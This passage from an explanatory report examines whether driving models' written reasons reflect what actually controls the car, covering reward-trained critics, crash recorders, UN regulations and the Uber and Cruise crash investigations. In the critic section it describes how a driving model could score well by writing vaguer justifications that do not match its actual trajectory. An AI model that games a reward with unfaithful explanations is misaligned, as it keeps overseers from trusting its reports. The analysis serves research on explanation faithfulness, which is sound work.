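A more direct approach is a concept-based planner, in which one part of the network estimates a few named quantities, such as "pedestrian in path" or "light is red", and another part plans using only those quantities. An engineer can then change "pedestrian in path" from yes to no and see whether the trajectory changes.

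The quantities can carry information that their names don't describe. Suppose the first part outputs 0.97 for "pedestrian in path" when the car has been slowing and 0.93 when it hasn't, and the screen shows both as "yes". If developers train the two parts together, the planner can learn to brake harder at 0.97. The car's past motion would then affect its braking, but the screen would show only the pedestrian. Rounding every value to 0 or 1 prevents this, but it also discards information about how certain the network is.

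Some planners bypass the outputs that people can read. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) describes UniAD, a well-known driving network with separate modules for tracking, mapping and predicting motion. Its learned planner takes the modules' internal features as input, and these may contain much more than the boxes and maps that an engineer sees.

The Chinese carmaker XPeng uses a short stated action instead. Its model, described in *XCoT-VLA* (2026), writes two to six labels from a fixed vocabulary before planning a six-second trajectory. For a right turn with a pedestrian nearby, it might write "prepare to turn right", "decelerate" and "yield to hazard". The labels always come in a set order, which simplifies training and also keeps the order from carrying hidden information, since three labels in free order could encode six different messages.

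XPeng made most of the training labels automatically. Software extracted the manoeuvre from the recorded drive, several vision-language models suggested causes, and the system kept the cause they agreed on most. These are again plausible reasons for somebody else's driving. During training, however, the planner receives the correct labels, which were partly derived from the path it has to reproduce. The labels can contain information missing from the images, such as an intended lane change, so training encourages the planner to use them.

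Besides the labels, the 24 positions that become the trajectory can still use the images, the route command and the car's own motion directly. The model could therefore output "yield to hazard" but slow down because of the car's past speed. It needs the images for distances, but the design doesn't limit them to that use.

XPeng's results show that the labels help with lane changes. After six seconds, the average sideways error was 1.62 metres without reasoning and 0.65 metres with the labels. It was 0.77 metres with ordinary written reasoning and 0.71 metres with compressed labels that left out the causes, so naming the causes accounts for little of the gain. XPeng reports no experiment that replaces "yield" with "keep speed" and checks whether the car stops yielding. That would be the most direct test of whether the labels control the driving.

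XPeng plans a further stage of training that would reward label sequences that lead to good trajectories, while keeping the trajectory part fixed. XPeng acknowledges that this training could still improve the trajectory without changing the labels, because the part that keeps learning also processes the images and the car's motion and could change its internal signals for those instead. XPeng has not yet published measurements for this stage.

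### Rewarding explanations that hold together

Foutter and colleagues leave the route open and try to train the network to be consistent. They first tested whether better driving brings better explanations. They compared an Alpamayo model's outputs on 200 recorded scenes before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two explanations for each scene differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers also compared the errors of the two trajectories.

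Reinforcement learning improved sideways accuracy most reliably when the new explanation was also better. But sideways accuracy also often improved when both explanations were equally good, when neither fitted the scene, and even when the annotator preferred the old one. When the two explanations were alike, the gains in accuracy along the road were similar whether or not the explanations fitted the scene. Some of the six categories contain few of the 200 scenes, so the finer differences are uncertain. Still, the evaluation shows that a trajectory can improve without the explanation improving.

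They then built a critic called Pinocchio, a four-billion-parameter model that checks the five links in their test of behavioural faithfulness, from image to trajectory. It was trained on 40,000 examples, some deliberately spoiled by swapping in a sentence or trajectory from another drive. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, judged the examples. On a sample of 100 that four people also checked, Gemini agreed with the human majority in 87 to 95% of cases, depending on the link. Pinocchio was 87% accurate overall, but only 78 to 81% accurate on the links from image to description and from description to justification.

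The driving model's reward combined the critic's verdicts with the trajectory error:

reward = −ADE + Σ ln P(link is consistent) + format term

If the critic gives all five links a probability of 0.9, the middle term is −0.5. If the probability of one link drops to 0.05, the term falls to −3.4. The model is therefore penalised as much for that contradiction as for an extra 2.9 metres of average displacement error (ADE), which gives it a strong incentive to avoid contradictions.

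Foutter and colleagues trained on drives from the United States and tested on about 20,000 scenes from Germany:

| Reward in training | ADE | All five links consistent |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Trajectory error | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| AI judge comparing with a reference answer | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Swapped reasoning | 4.20 m | 43.9% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

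The advertised gains of 4% and 18% are percentage points, from 57.5 and 43.4 to 61.4. Pinocchio did best on the two links involving the trajectory, while the AI judge did better on the two involving describing and interpreting the scene. Gemini also scored this final test, which may have favored a model trained to score well with a critic that was itself trained on Gemini's judgments.

The last experiment used 66 of the German scenes. Gemini added a hazard to each, such as a fire, a fallen cyclist or a vehicle driving the wrong way, and then judged whether the models responded. Full success required the reasoning and the trajectory to respond consistently to the hazard. The model trained with Pinocchio managed this in five scenes (7.6%) and Alpamayo-1.5 in three (4.6%). This is the 1.6-fold improvement, but with so few successes the difference could easily be chance.

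The trajectories alone give somewhat better evidence. The Pinocchio model's path responded appropriately in 31.8% of scenes, compared with 15.4% for Alpamayo-1.5. Alpamayo also differs in design and training data, so the model trained on trajectory error is a fairer comparison. It reached 24.2%, only five scenes fewer than the Pinocchio model.

### Does the critic reward faithfulness or neat text?

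Pinocchio uses only the model's outputs, so it could not tell the imaginary Models A and B apart. Foutter and colleagues accept this limit.

As with Alpamayo's consistency reward, a model can raise its score by rewriting its justification without changing the trajectory. It can even do this by making the justification vaguer, because Gemini is instructed to count a justification as consistent with the trajectory if it makes no specific claim about movement. "Proceeding with care through the junction" would pass that check whether the car sped up or slowed down.

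Yet the pressure towards consistency may also strengthen the real connection between the reasoning and the trajectory. The model generates its trajectory after its reasoning, and basing the trajectory on the reasoning is one simple way to make the two agree. An overwriting test on the trained models would show whether they learned to do this, but Foutter and colleagues do not report one.

Their "swapped reasoning" reward came closest to testing the connection during training. It replaced the model's text with text for a different manoeuvre and measured how probable the model's original path then became:

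reward = tanh(10 · [p(path | own text) − average p(path | swapped text)])

The reward is high if the original path becomes less likely under the wrong text, so the text has to influence the path somehow. But the reward doesn't measure whether "turn right" makes a right turn more likely. A better version would measure this too.

This reward hardly improved consistency, which reached 43.9% compared with 43.4% for trajectory error alone. The consistency score measures agreement between text and driving, which is what Pinocchio rewards. The swapped-text model may have come to depend more on its reasoning without any change in this score. The comparison therefore doesn't show which model's stated reasons are more likely to be its real ones, even though the result seems to favour Pinocchio.

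### What the designs cost

The learned designs are hard to rank because their tests use different roads, time spans and measures of error. Each row below is best read on its own:

| Design | Driving error, without and with it | Known weakness in unusual cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues: copied planner reasons | 0.47 m, 0.26 m | Inherits the blind spots of its teachers |
| *XCoT-VLA*: stated action labels | 1.65 m, 1.32 m (along the road) | Misread traffic rules, negotiation with other drivers |
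| Foutter and colleagues: consistency critic | 4.17 m, 4.32 m | Full success in only 5 of 66 painted hazards |

Pinocchio reduces accuracy by about 4% compared with training on trajectory error alone. The critic adds no delay on the road because it is used only in training, but the car still has to write several sentences. XPeng measured 3.25 milliseconds for each additional word or label on an H100, a data-centre chip. It estimated 279 to 307 milliseconds for 80 words or parts of words, and 39 to 66 milliseconds for six labels. A car that replans 12 times a second has 83 milliseconds for each plan. At 10 metres per second, the car would travel about three metres during the longer reasoning. If the text steers the car, as these designs intend, mistakes in the text will also affect the driving.

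Hand-written rules don't make the car wait for a model to generate text, and they give the strongest guarantee about the choice, but they cover the fewest situations. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) concludes that such rules are easy to interpret but hard to extend to unusual cases, while learned planners are flexible but not explicitly bound by rules. Gao and colleagues say that today's driverless fleets use rule-based planners, but Waymo describes using a learned decoder with a separate validation layer.

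Many developers now combine learned and rule-based planning. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* reports that the strongest recent planners on nuPlan, a benchmark built from real drives, mix learning with rule-based selection or refinement. Some of that success may come from how the benchmark is scored, since one leading rule-based planner scores its candidate plans with a very similar formula.

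In a combined system, a network may propose twenty trajectories and a rulebook may pick one. The log can record exactly why the rulebook picked that trajectory over the other nineteen. But if the network never proposed stopping, the log cannot explain why the car did not stop, because the reason lies in the network, which has no written rules.

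## What do vehicles record, and can it show why they acted?

A log of rules and rejected trajectories exists only if a developer decides to build it. Vehicle law deals with two simpler kinds of recorder. An event data recorder stores speed, braking and restraint data from the seconds around a crash. A data storage system for automated driving, or DSSAD, records when the software was driving and when it handed control to a person.

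### The event data recorder

An event data recorder continually writes each new reading over the oldest one in temporary memory, a step that UN Regulation 160 calls "capture". When a crash triggers the recorder, it copies the last few seconds of readings into permanent memory. The crash may cut the car's power, so the recorder needs capacitors that hold enough charge to finish the copying.

In the United States, Part 563 of the federal transport regulations governs event data recorders. *Event Data Recorders* (2026), by the US road-safety agency NHTSA, explains that the recorder responds when an airbag or similar device fires or when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. The recorder must then keep five seconds of readings from before the crash, taken twice a second. Part 563 does not require vehicles to have a recorder, but the campaign group Advocates for Highway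 and Auto Safety told NHTSA that over 99% of them do.

Five seconds of data often did not cover the critical manoeuvre at an intersection or before a car left the road. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) therefore raised the requirement to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second. Carmakers asked for more time to comply. The 2026 rule phases in the change between September 2028 and September 2031, with later dates for small manufacturers, so a car built today may still keep only five seconds.

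Regulation 160 uses similar triggers and adds one for cars with a device that protects pedestrians, such as a pop-up bonnet. The recorder must also respond when that device fires. In March 2026 the UN's working group on recorders chose a rate of ten readings a second despite industry objections, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN papers on vehicle rules. The group's timetable, as listed on the site, schedules that amendment for March 2027.

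Under the US Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the recorded data belongs to the vehicle's owner or lessee. Anyone else needs consent or a court order to access it, unless one of a few legal exceptions applies. EU law requires recorders to leave out anything that identifies the individual car, and makes the data available to national authorities for accident research.

### Who was driving?

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), which covers automated lane keeping, set the first international rule on data storage systems for automated driving (DSSADs). Automated lane keeping systems drive the car on motorway-type roads while a person stays ready to take over. The DSSAD makes an entry when somebody switches the system on or off, when the system prompts the driver to take over, when an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends, and when the car detects a collision or a severe failure. Each entry has a date,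 a time accurate to one second and, where appropriate, a reason.

That last field makes Regulation 157 unusual, because it legally requires reasons to be recorded. The reasons are codes from a fixed list, which includes the driver pressing the button or turning the wheel, and the system asking for a handover because of a planned event, an unplanned event or a fault. The software can write the code at the moment the condition is met, so the code has a good chance of being faithful. But the codes explain only why control changed hands, not why the car braked or changed course while the software was driving.

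Most driving leaves no entry. Regulation 157 treats braking as an emergency manoeuvre if the system demands a deceleration of more than 5 metres per second squared. A gentle stop at 2 metres per second squared is below that threshold, so it isn't recorded as an emergency manoeuvre, whatever caused it.

The DSSAD's entries are so small that it can hold months of them. A note to the Regulation equates 2,500 time stamps with about six months of use, after which new entries replace the oldest. In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* asks manufacturers to explain how to download the data and how long the car keeps it.

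### The new UN rules

In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two regulations that extend the DSSAD to automated driving in general. Regulation 185 is for countries whose authorities approve a vehicle before it goes on sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 can also serve countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

The DSSAD they describe stores much more. A guidance document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lists time-stamped events for it to record, such as the car leaving the conditions it was designed for or falling back to a safe state. When a collision or similar event triggers it, the DSSAD also records a period of continuous data on the car's motion and what its sensors picked up. The working group agreed on a definition of "detected objects" in February 2026. Two months later it proposed requiring camera images from seven seconds before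 the trigger to seven seconds after, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* also requires that investigators be able to retrieve the data through an interface that follows a public standard, whether the car stores the data on board or elsewhere. Manufacturers must supply the information needed to interpret the data, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft. Without that information, an outsider could download the file and still not know what its codes mean.

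In 2022 the responsible UN working party agreed that a DSSAD should help authorities monitor safety and identify when the system was in control, and that its use in liability cases was secondary (GlobalAutoRegs has the minutes). Finding out why the software chose a manoeuvre was never the main purpose. In *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, Chen and Hynd (2025) advised the British government that the new recorder should store enough data to answer "what happened?" and "how did the ADS [automated driving system] respond?" They also proposed comparing the car's recorded behaviour with what its maker had claimed it would do. This comparison can show that the car didn't behave as claimed, but establishing why requires further evidence.

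### What is in force in December 2026

The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the new regulation, Regulation 185, on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. In June, UN News (2026) had reported that it would probably take effect about a month later.

| Rule | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
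|---|---|---|
| US Part 563 | Event data recorders | In force; longer recording from September 2028 |
| UN Regulation 160 | Event data recorders | In force; amendment due in 2027 |
| UN Regulation 157 | DSSAD for automated lane keeping | In force since January 2021 |
| UN Regulation 185 | DSSAD for automated driving in general | Not yet in force |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | The same, for use in national law | Adopted, with no direct effect on manufacturers |
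| China's GB 44497-2024 | Recorders for automated driving | In force since January 2026 |

The global regulation has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own law. A country can also decline to adopt it and give its reasons, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Sidley expects that the United States "almost certainly will not" adopt the UN text. China already has its own mandatory recorder standard, and its delegate told a UN meeting in January 2026 that a wider national regulation would build on the global draft with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The EU has separate approval rules for vehicles without a driver, also published on EUR-Lex.

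Most of the robotaxis considered here operate in the United States, where no federal rule requires them to carry a DSSAD. California's Vehicle Code does require an automated vehicle to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, in a form nobody can overwrite, and to preserve it for three years. Sensor data are the most useful thing to keep, but the law does not require the vehicle to store the software's plans.

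Since 2021, an NHTSA order has also required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. In 2026 NHTSA asked for approval to collect these reports for another three years, with lighter requirements that it says focus more sharply on safety-critical information. Each report includes the company's written account of the crash. Any reason the account gives for the car's behaviour is the company's claim, which someone still has to check against the data.

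### One collision, two recorders

Suppose the crosswalk scene ends in a collision. A driverless car is travelling at 10 metres per second when a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead. The car holds its speed for 1.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared and hits her at about 4.5 metres per second (16 km/h). The company says the car braked late because a parked van had hidden her.

The event data recorder may not have stored anything. If the car weighs 2,000 kilograms and the pedestrian 75, and they move together after the impact, the car loses

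75 / (2,000 + 75) × 4.5 ≈ 0.16 metres per second

or about 0.6 km/h. The threshold is 8 km/h. Chen and Hynd give this as a weakness of the older recorders, which typically respond only to crashes severe enough to fire the airbags.

Even if something else triggered the recorder, it would time the braking only roughly. The car began braking 1.4 seconds before the impact. At two readings a second, the recorder would show the brake off 1.5 seconds before the impact and on at 1.0. An investigator would know only that braking began somewhere in that half-second, during which the car travelled more than four metres. Ten readings a second would narrow the interval to a tenth of a second.

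A DSSAD of the new kind would help much more. Its images would show whether the van hid the pedestrian. If its list of detected objects included her 2.5 seconds before the impact, the software had detected her more than a second before it started to brake. The van blocking the view could not account for that delay, so the company would have to find another explanation.

| Question | Event data recorder, if triggered | DSSAD under the new UN rules |
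|---|---|---|
| How fast was the car going? | Yes | Yes |
| Was software driving? | In some versions | Yes |
| Could the cameras see her? | No | Yes |
| Had the software detected her? | No | Yes, if she is on the object list |
| Did the car brake because of her? | No | No |
| Why did it wait? | No | Only by ruling out some answers |

The last two questions are about operative reasons. The planner may have predicted that she would stop at the edge of the lane, or put too little weight on collision risk. An end-to-end network may have braked because of the crosswalk markings, not because of her. A separate safety layer may have overridden a plan to drive on. The recorded speeds, images and object list would be the same in each case.

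Data from a DSSAD can therefore refute a stated reason more easily than confirm one. This is still useful, because "the car could not see her" is an obvious excuse for a company to offer. The DSSAD is less useful when a car brakes for a shadow and harms nobody, because nothing triggers the recorder. The UN group has started to discuss near misses but has not yet settled what counts as one.

### Proposals to record reasons

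In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, who study the ethics of robots, made the more ambitious proposal that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant parts of the machine's internal state. They called the box "ethical" because it is meant to help investigators discover how and why a robot caused an accident, so that people can be held responsible. The box itself makes no ethical judgements.

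In 2022 they and their colleagues published a draft open standard for social robots, which interact with people in places such as homes and care homes. It covers the robot's control decisions as well as its sensors and motors. The equivalent in a modular car would be to save what the planner chose and which rule or scoring term decided that choice, much as a rulebook planner can.

An end-to-end network is harder to fit into this scheme because it may never compute anything that corresponds to "yield". Developers would have to add a component that fills in the decision field from the trajectory or the network's internal state. If that component works from the finished trajectory, the recorded decision will be a post-hoc rationalisation.

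A second proposal is IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from IEEE, an engineers' association. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users, accident investigators and the authorities that certify safety. To meet one of the levels for users, a system must briefly explain what it has just done. To meet the next, it must tell users what it would do in a given situation.

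An answer like "I would have kept my speed without the pedestrian" is more useful for finding the reasons behind a car's action than "I slowed for the pedestrian," which only describes a past event. An engineer can recreate the situation without the pedestrian and see whether the car keeps its speed.

IEEE 7001 also defines information as transparent only if it is honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour and suited to the person receiving it. A convincing explanation of why a car braked fails this definition if it has nothing to do with the actual cause. An assessor can't tell this from the explanation alone, so the definition's usefulness depends on the evidence the car keeps.

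### What an adequate record would contain

To reconstruct a decision, an investigator needs records of the software's inputs, processing and outputs. The table lists the main items and roughly how much data each would produce in the 20 seconds before a crash. The sizes are calculated for an imagined car with four full-HD cameras that makes ten decisions a second, tracks 50 objects and compares 20 trajectories for each decision.

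| What to keep | Why | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images, as the network received them | A tester can remove the pedestrian only from images that still exist | 5 GB uncompressed |
| Ego history, route command and map version | The car may have braked because it was already slowing | Under 0.1 MB |
| Tracked objects | They separate a late detection from a late decision | 0.4 MB |
| All candidate trajectories and their costs | The rejected plans show what the car could have done and why it did not | 2 MB |
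| Random seeds | The same images can lead to different text and a different path | Under 0.01 MB |
| Software and weight version | An update can change the decision | A few bytes |
| Overrides by a safety layer or remote staff | The operative reason may lie outside the network | Under 0.1 MB |
| Any text produced | It is the stated reason that needs checking | 0.02 MB |

The version entry is tiny because it only identifies the software. The developer must also archive the network, which takes about 4 GB for two billion parameters at two bytes each. One copy is enough for every car that runs that version. Some systems carry information from one decision to the next, such as the previous plan, and the record has to include that too. Lidar and radar data would add to the total.

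It is easy to forget to record the random seed, but changing the seed alone often changed Alpamayo-R1's explanation. Without the original seed, an investigator who reruns the model and gets a different explanation or path can't tell whether the difference comes from a software change or from chance.

The log should include rejected plans because the chosen trajectory alone reveals little about why the planner selected it. Suppose the list for the moment when the pedestrian stepped out includes a gentle stop with a cost of 6 and holding speed with a cost of 5. The planner evaluated stopping but selected holding speed because its cost was slightly lower, so an engineer should check the weights used to calculate those costs. If no candidate included braking, the fault lies in whatever generated the candidates, not in the weights. An end-to-end network that produces a single trajectory may have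 no rejected plans to save, which makes it more important to save the images, network and seed.

### Why the text alone is not enough

The written explanation is among the smallest items to store and the easiest to read, so a developer might want to keep only that. The log would then contain just the car's stated reasons, and it would be identical for the imaginary Models A and B, even though the text controlled the braking in only one of them.

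The text is more useful when other items are stored with it, because it can't be checked on its own. An investigator can use the images to check whether there was a pedestrian, and the object list to check whether the software detected one. An engineer with the network and the seed can change the text or erase the pedestrian and test whether the car would still have braked.

A record should also give the time of each piece of text and name the component that produced it. Otherwise a sentence written before the trajectory will look the same in the file as an answer an engineer obtained the next day.

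### Storage, privacy and trade secrets

Even the small American recorder caused a dispute about storage. Ten data elements with 200 readings each, at two bytes a reading, take up about 4 kilobytes. Suppliers told NHTSA that the longer recording might require larger memory and capacitors, which could in turn require new circuit boards and possibly new crash tests. Safety campaigners replied that the extra memory was small. NHTSA estimated that the delay would save the industry between $36 million and $90 million from 2027 to 2030.

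The imagined decision record is more than a million times larger than an event data recorder's, but storing it is easier than that ratio suggests. An event data recorder sits in a small airbag module and has to finish writing even if the module has just lost power, whereas a robotaxi's driving computer can write to a large drive throughout the trip or send the data elsewhere. Images also make up almost all of the decision record. The other items in the table total less than 3 MB, or about 0.05%, so a company that already saves the images can't plausibly say it lacks the space to save the rejected plans.

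At this rate the four cameras produce about 900 GB an hour, so instead of saving everything, a car would normally keep recent footage in a rolling buffer and save only the part around a triggering event. Compression reduces the volume, but most video compression also changes the pixels. Even mild image noise could shift Alpamayo-R1's planned path, so a developer who stores compressed images should check that the network still plans the same path from them.

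Images are also the most sensitive item, because they show the faces and number plates of people who never agreed to ride in the car. Blurring the faces protects these people but alters the evidence, and it could remove the cue that mattered, such as whether a pedestrian was looking at the car. Restricting access to the original is better for an investigation than blurring the only copy. A single owner's records raise a different privacy concern, because the time stamps show when someone was driving. The draft UN guidance lets a car display whether its system was on or off but restricts access to the times.

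Companies have reason to keep decision records secret, because a competitor could estimate a planner's weights from the scores it gave to twenty rejected trajectories in each of thousands of decisions. NHTSA already lets companies submit a full version of a document for its staff and a public version with confidential business information removed. Decision records could work the same way, with the regulator or an accident investigator seeing the scores and the public seeing the conclusions.

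Disclosure may not be enough for end-to-end systems. In October 2026 Japan asked the UN group on automated driving to consider specific requirements for these systems, because outsiders can see little of how they make decisions, their behaviour is hard to reproduce and the root cause of an accident is hard to find (GlobalAutoRegs summarises Japan's paper). The group's next phase begins in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and its drafts are due by January 2029. The group will also take over responsibility for the DSSAD. A separate group will work on event data recorders for automated vehicles, including how to make their data survive a fire.

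### Protection against alteration

A record is weak evidence if the company whose car crashed could have edited it. The new UN rules require protection against manipulation, and an IEEE group wanted NHTSA to go further. The group warned that someone with access to a car's diagnostic port could delete the data after a crash. It recommended IEEE 1616.1, a standard that uses encrypted keys to limit access to the owner and those with a legal right to the data. NHTSA made only the timing changes it had already proposed.

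Locks keep outsiders away from the data, but the manufacturer may hold the keys. A common remedy is to chain the entries together with a hash function H, which turns any file into a short fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Each fingerprint depends on the current entry and the previous fingerprint. If somebody changes "pedestrian detected at 2.5 seconds" to "1.5 seconds", that entry's fingerprint and all the ones after it no longer match. The manufacturer could still recalculate the whole chain, so the car would have to send its latest fingerprint to a regulator or another outside body at regular intervals. A fingerprint is typically 32 bytes and reveals nothing useful about the underlying images or costs, so a company can commit to a record without disclosing it.

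## What have crash investigations established about a car's reasons?

Investigators have explained some crashes in detail, mainly because they could examine the software's internal records as well as the car's speed and braking.

### Why Uber's test car did not brake in time

On 18 March 2018 a Volvo SUV driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with experimental driving software. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact.

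The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, obtained Uber's data from the trip and a playback of what the sensors picked up. The car was travelling at 44 mph (about 20 metres per second) when its software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, which left plenty of time to stop.

One software module labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". Another predicted where the object would go, using its past positions and a goal that depended on its label. For example, the software gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave no goal to an object labelled "other", so it predicted that the object would stay where it was.

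To work out an object's velocity from its positions, a program needs at least two of them:

velocity = (latest position − earlier position) / time between them

Whenever an object's label changed, Uber's software stopped using its earlier positions. It then had only one position to work with and could not tell that the object was moving. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists what happened to the pedestrian:

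| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's way |
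| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

Each time the software gave her a new label, it discarded her earlier movement, which showed that she was crossing. When a label lasted long enough for the software to use her movement again, it predicted that she would travel along the road instead of across it, because that was the goal attached to the label. Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, none of the predicted paths conflicted with the car's own. The car then planned to steer around her to the right, but 0.3 seconds later this was no longer possible.

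A second design choice then made the software delay braking for one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very sudden change in braking. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because false alarms could have caused unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. During the delay, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

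The car had begun to slow about a second and a half before the impact. The NTSB found that it was slowing for a planned right turn at the next junction. Anyone who saw only its speed might have wrongly concluded that it was reacting to the pedestrian.

### Which design choice mattered most?

The timing suggests that the wrong predictions mattered more than the one-second delay. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was roughly 22 metres from the point of impact. Even if it had braked immediately at a constant 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed almost 27 metres to stop.

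The software also let braking increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. If the car had started to brake harder at once within that limit, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 30 mph. With the limit of 20 that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at about 22 mph. These rough estimates ignore the time the brakes take to respond. The collision would have been less violent at either speed, but it would still have happened.

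By contrast, 3.9 seconds before the impact, the car was still 74 metres away. If the software had predicted then that she would cross, the car could have stopped in time by braking steadily at 2.7 metres per second squared.

The main reasons the car drove on were therefore two features of its prediction software. The software discarded an object's past positions when the object's label changed, and it never assigned the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was not at a crosswalk. The car had no rule to ignore people who crossed elsewhere. These features together produced the behaviour, so a list of the car's driving rules would not have revealed it. The NTSB considered the risk foreseeable, since Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators reported sometimes meeting people crossing mid-block.

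Two simulations support this explanation. In one, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software, which kept past positions and no longer delayed emergency braking. Uber reported that this version recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Researchers run similar causal tests on driving models, but by changing the scene rather than the software. Uber changed several things at once, including how the software labelled the pedestrian, so the simulation cannot isolate the effect of keeping her past positions.

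The other simulation concerned Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Switching that system off was therefore another operative reason the car failed to brake, although that reason lay outside the driving software.

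The reason for the changing labels remains unclear. The NTSB wrote that the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. But according to the same report, the software could identify pedestrians there and just didn't assign them a goal. The missing crosswalk therefore explains the wrongly predicted path better than the wrong labels.

Investigators compared Uber's data on the car's movements with separate recordings from Volvo's factory-fitted modules, and the two agreed. But only Uber's data recorded which labels and paths its software had produced.

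### How Cruise's robotaxi misread a collision

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise's filing with a state regulator (Cruise, 2024) contains two reports that the company commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with officials, and the engineering firm Exponent looked for the technical causes.

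The car had tracked the pedestrian accurately until the other vehicle, a Nissan, hit her. After that, the software recognised her only intermittently. The car braked at the last moment because its sensors had detected "occupied space" ahead. The software was reacting to an obstacle it could not identify, so "braking for a pedestrian" would have misreported its reason, even though there was a pedestrian in front of the car.

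After a collision, the response of Cruise's software depended partly on which side of the car had been hit. It determined the side from where it had been tracking objects just before the impact. The lidar sensors it relied on could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was sticking out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. That required the car to pull over to the outermost lane, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

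The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move. But the software's map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software calculated that the car had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop. The car set off again less than a tenth of a second after stopping.

Exponent calls the wrong impact location the root cause of this movement and the map error a contributing factor. Its description of the software implies the following:

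| Impact location | Map | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Pulls over, as happened |
| Right | Wrong | Emergency stop |
| Wrong | Right | Stays, because it is already in the outermost lane |

Correcting either error would have kept the car in San Francisco where it was, so both were operative reasons by the causal definition. By contrast, when a car brakes for both a pedestrian and a vehicle ahead, either alone would have been enough to make it brake.

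Exponent also found that misjudging the woman's position affected the car's choice to drive on, but failing to recognise her as a person did not. Nobody could have worked this out from the video alone, because it depended on the software treating every object other than a motor vehicle as if it were a pedestrian after a collision.

The car's final stop is just as easy to misinterpret. The pedestrian's body was holding back the car, and one rear wheel was no longer turning in step with the others. The software took this for a fault and stopped the car. Its sensors had briefly detected her legs, but that detection did not cause the stop. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combines the two commissioned reports into one timeline. He points out that without the apparent fault, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

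### Could the car have avoided hitting her?

Exponent calculated that the car would have missed the pedestrian completely if it had started braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. It sent the brake command 0.25 seconds before impact. Koopman correctly concludes that physics did not rule out stopping in time, but the car would have had to respond with almost no delay unless it had predicted the danger.

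The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, in full view of the Cruise car's cameras. Exponent writes that the second collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the first. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation, which shows that a car that took two seconds to react would still have braked early enough to avoid the second collision.

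Exponent's comparison of the car with a human driver is better supported. It estimates that people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and that a reasonable driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. But it says an alert driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking what had happened.

The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with the two colliding. It checked whether either path would cross the car's, but it did not account for what might happen after a collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian. Exponent lists this lack of anticipation as a contributing factor.

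### What Cruise told its regulators

The car's error should be judged separately from the company's conduct afterwards. The explanation "side impact, pulling over" would have accurately described the software's decision, even though it was wrong about the collision. The company's reports left out something that its staff knew.

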